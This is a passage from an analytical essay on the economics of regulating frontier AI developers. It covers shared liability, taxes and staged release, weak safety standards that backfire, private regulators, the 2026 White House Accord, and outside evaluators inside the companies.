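Full cover would be hard to buy because major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It would also be expensive. If charged every year, the fair premium of $25 billion calculated earlier for a careful developer would take about three-quarters of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. Legislators under pressure from developers would probably require much less cover. If the developer worth $0.8 trillion had to insure only the first $100 billion of harm, the company and its insurer together could pay for 18% of the accident, up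 from 16% without insurance.

Friedman proposes that when a frontier developer is ruined and cannot pay all it owes, the other frontier developers pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. The US government already charges banks for deposit insurance in a similar way.

Suppose five developers are each worth $0.8 trillion and one of them causes the $5 trillion accident. All five would lose everything, and the victims could receive up to $4 trillion instead of $0.8 trillion. The developer responsible would lose no more than before, so the safety programme would still be worth only $4 billion to it. But the programme would now also be worth $4 billion to each of the other four developers, so together the five would value it at $20 billion, twice its cost.

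Shared liability therefore depends on rivals acting on their new interest in one another's safety. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, share safety tools and agree to outside audits. They could also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have, and charge careless members more. But each rival would prefer the others to pay for these measures, and a developer that guards its trade secrets will not welcome a competitor's inspectors. The companies might also need an exemption from antitrust law, which they could misuse to keep out newcomers.

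Shared liability would make every developer pay for a rival's disaster, which can turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. It helps less if a developer believes a rival will cause a disaster no matter what the developer does. That developer expects to lose its assets anyway, so it may as well compete for the prize.

Sharing the cost might also tempt a company to take more risks. Friedman's main answer is to make the other companies pay only after the responsible company has used up its own assets. He adds that it may sometimes be better to keep that company solvent, for example if it is close to a safety breakthrough or if a more reckless buyer might acquire its technology.

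A government facing the ruin of all its leading AI companies at once would have strong reasons to rescue them, and developers that expected a rescue would take less care. Under a similar scheme for nuclear power, American reactor owners share the cost of an accident that exceeds one plant's insurance, but Congress has capped the industry's total liability at roughly $16 billion.

### Taxes and staged release

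Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm that a company does to outsiders. If the government collected it after the harm occurred, it would work much like liability. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a tax leads to the best outcome in their model if the developer can pay it and agrees with the government about the risk. A developer that thinks the risk is a tenth of the government's estimate also expects to pay a tenth as much, so it still takes too little care.

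Taxing expected harm in advance avoids part of this problem. Suppose the government puts the risk of the $5 trillion accident at 1% and charges $50 billion, or half as much if the developer adopts the safety programme. The developer would spend $10 billion on the programme to save $25 billion in tax, even if it believed the risk was close to zero.

The advance tax fails when developers also learn about a product by releasing it. In the model, a developer can release an AI system to a limited number of users and use the results to decide whether to sell it to everyone. A larger test is more likely to reveal a danger, but it also exposes more people to that danger. An optimistic developer expects the test to lead to a profitable launch, so it values the test more than the government does and tests on too many people. Under one version of the model's formula, a developer that expects twice the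 later gain tests the system on four times as many people.

The right tax would have to offset this optimism, but the government cannot see what a developer believes. Asking developers does not help, because optimists would owe more tax and so would pretend to be pessimists. A single rate for all developers leaves some tests too large and others too small.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages instead:

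1. The government estimates the harm. If the expected benefit is larger, it allows an immediate release to everyone. If not, it limits the number of people who can use the system during a test.
2. After the test, the government revises its estimate and either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The government does not need to know what the developer believes, because any developer at least as optimistic as the government will want to sell up to the limit. The rule also works in the model when a developer cannot pay for all the harm, and when users ignore harm the product does to them. Guerreiro and colleagues see a voluntary version of the first stage in Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, but Anthropic itself decided the size of that test and what counted as passing.

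The model assumes that harm grows with the number of users and stops when the developer withdraws the system. This fits a chatbot that misleads people, but not the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased AI model. If a release cannot be reversed, the government has nothing to decide at a second stage and can only allow or forbid the system at the start.

The rule also assumes that the government's estimate is right and that officials act on it. Guerreiro and colleagues call regulatory capture a significant risk but leave it out of their model. Officials who had to approve every full release would have the same reasons to be too cautious as the drug regulators described earlier. A government that instead collected billions in AI taxes would have a stake in the industry's growth, as the offshore drilling agency did.

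### How a weak standard can backfire

A minimum standard can stop a race to cut safety, because no company can gain by going below it. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard can leave products less safe than no standard.

In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, adapts it for customers. Both can spend money on safety and performance, and they split the revenue. A simplified version with safety alone shows the problem. Suppose each point of safety adds $1 million to revenue, which the two companies share equally. A company that adds x points pays (x²/100) million dollars, so each point costs more than the one before.

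Without regulation, each company adds 25 points, and the product reaches 50. Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 points.

1. The developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 40 points even if the original system has none.
2. The developer therefore adds nothing. It loses $5 million in revenue but saves $6.25 million in costs.
3. The specialist adds all 40 points, because a small profit is better than leaving the market.
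4. The product ends up with 40 points instead of 50.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit ($m) | Specialist's profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Finished product must have 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20.00 | 4.00 |
| Developer must add 30 | 30 | 25 | 55 | 18.50 | 21.25 |
| Developer must add 50, finished product must have 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

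The last row shows that regulation can also make both companies better off. Each wants to add more safety if the other does too, but without a rule neither can rely on the other to do so. Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects occur across a broad class of cost structures. A weak standard can backfire when it applies to the specialist alone or to both companies, but not when it applies only to the developer.

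In Tsoy's model of one AI provider and several competing businesses, a minimum standard on either side of the market increases spending on safety, so the backfiring effect does not appear. Very strict standards cut profits, however, and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. He attributes the difference in results to how Laufer and colleagues describe the cost of safety, and to the fact that they do not directly model competition between the businesses or bargaining over fees. Bargaining may matter because a business that has to do more safety work itself will pay less for the AI model. The provider then loses money by leaving the work to the businesses, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it keeps a fixed share of the revenue.

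Nobody has tested which model better describes the AI market, but the disagreement between them is a reason to apply standards to developers as well as to the companies that use their AI systems. Political pressure often opposes standards for developers. The White House framework of March 2026, for example, would have stopped states from regulating AI development. Companies also most readily accept standards they already meet, but in Laufer and colleagues' model, the standards that can backfire are those at or below the existing level of safety.

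### Who pays a private regulator?

Governments struggle to write technical rules for AI because they have few experts and the technology changes quickly. Companies have the expertise, but the public has not chosen them to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a compromise in which governments set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators and could switch between them.

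The private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but they would not be free to compete by being lenient, because the government would audit their results and could take away their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would attract money and engineers to overseeing AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

The weak point is that the regulated company pays the regulator. A private regulator with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves for a more lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it.

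Hadfield and Clark treat the credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings. They blame the agencies' failures on a lack of oversight, since the law shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes and no government body formally supervised them. They blame the 737 MAX failures on underfunded oversight. They conclude that private regulation works only if the government pays for strong supervision and is willing to use it.

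An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, auditors instead received random assignments and a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their work. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

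Frontier AI is a hard case for this kind of market. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, but only a few companies build frontier models. They also acknowledge that two or three clients would not support much competition between regulators. Results are also difficult to measure. A government can identify a bad regulator of self-driving cars from the accident rate, but a regulator of frontier models could be careless for years before a disaster happened. In Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons, government-appointed experts judge whether the tests justify "high confidence", so the government would still need many of the experts it lacks.

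Dean Ball makes a related proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could choose whether to seek certification from a licensed private body, which would audit them every year. In return, courts could not hold certified developers liable when customers misused their models. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped during a test, and would lose the protection if they behaved recklessly.

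Ball's proposal addresses a different cause, the fear that unpredictable lawsuits will make developers too cautious. He argues that a general-purpose technology has so many possible misuses that its maker cannot sensibly pay for them all, just as an electricity company does not pay for crimes committed with its power. But protecting certified developers from lawsuits also removes a reason to prevent misuse, so safety improves only if the certificate requires more care than developers took under the threat of being sued. And if courts rarely held developers liable, few would accept an annual audit in exchange for that protection.

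Ball would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body by letting the government revoke a careless body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. A developer would then have reason to avoid a body with reckless clients. The threat is weaker if one lenient body certifies most of the industry, because revoking its licence would expose all the leading developers to lawsuits at once. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a body's staff can come from AI companies and making them sell their shares in those companies.

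### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

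The Accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for hacking and for dangers involving biological or chemical weapons
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems
- An independent external auditor or evaluator
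- An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later, but it would not be fined.

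These controls could help a company that underestimates its own risks, because an auditor may notice what managers have missed. They do less to address the race between companies. Gan applies his model of three competing companies to the Accord and finds that it would not slow them down, since each would still gain as much by finishing early. More productive safety research may even lead companies to move faster. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their original pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing power used for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

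Gan's result follows partly from his model having no auditor who could delay a launch. A board committee that took a bad audit seriously might slow a company down. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the Accord does not require them to publish the results, so outsiders may never learn that an audit went badly.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies promised that by the end of the year they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, but said only that they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. At the time of the meeting, it was too early to tell whether the companies would keep these promises.

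The government may still add some legal pressure. Crowell & Moring report that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from early October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The task force is also considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, leads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several developers. Baker Botts report that Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors.

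An agreement among companies to limit their speed would act directly on the race, unlike the Accord, but competitors that jointly delay their products can resemble a cartel. Gan suggests that the law could distinguish agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, though he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Each company would also have a reason to break the limit secretly, so the companies would need some way to check on one another.

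### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit outside evaluators, who could provide that check. An evaluator who works inside a company can see whether staff ignored a worrying test result, which an auditor who reads only the final report may miss.

Such evaluators address the lack of information behind several other problems. An insurer could use their findings to charge careless developers more. Customers could pay for testing without relying on the developer's word. Rivals that had agreed to slow down could learn whether the others had done so, but Fudenberg and Koh showed that better monitoring does not guarantee cooperation when trust is very low.

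METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which suggests that outside access is useful. But according to Mowshowitz, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Those secrets are a legitimate concern, since an evaluator who moved to a competitor could take them along. A government could reduce the problem by requiring evaluators to keep commercial information confidential but report serious dangers to an agency. It could also require companies to give evaluators access, so that evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill the way the UK AI Security Institute does.
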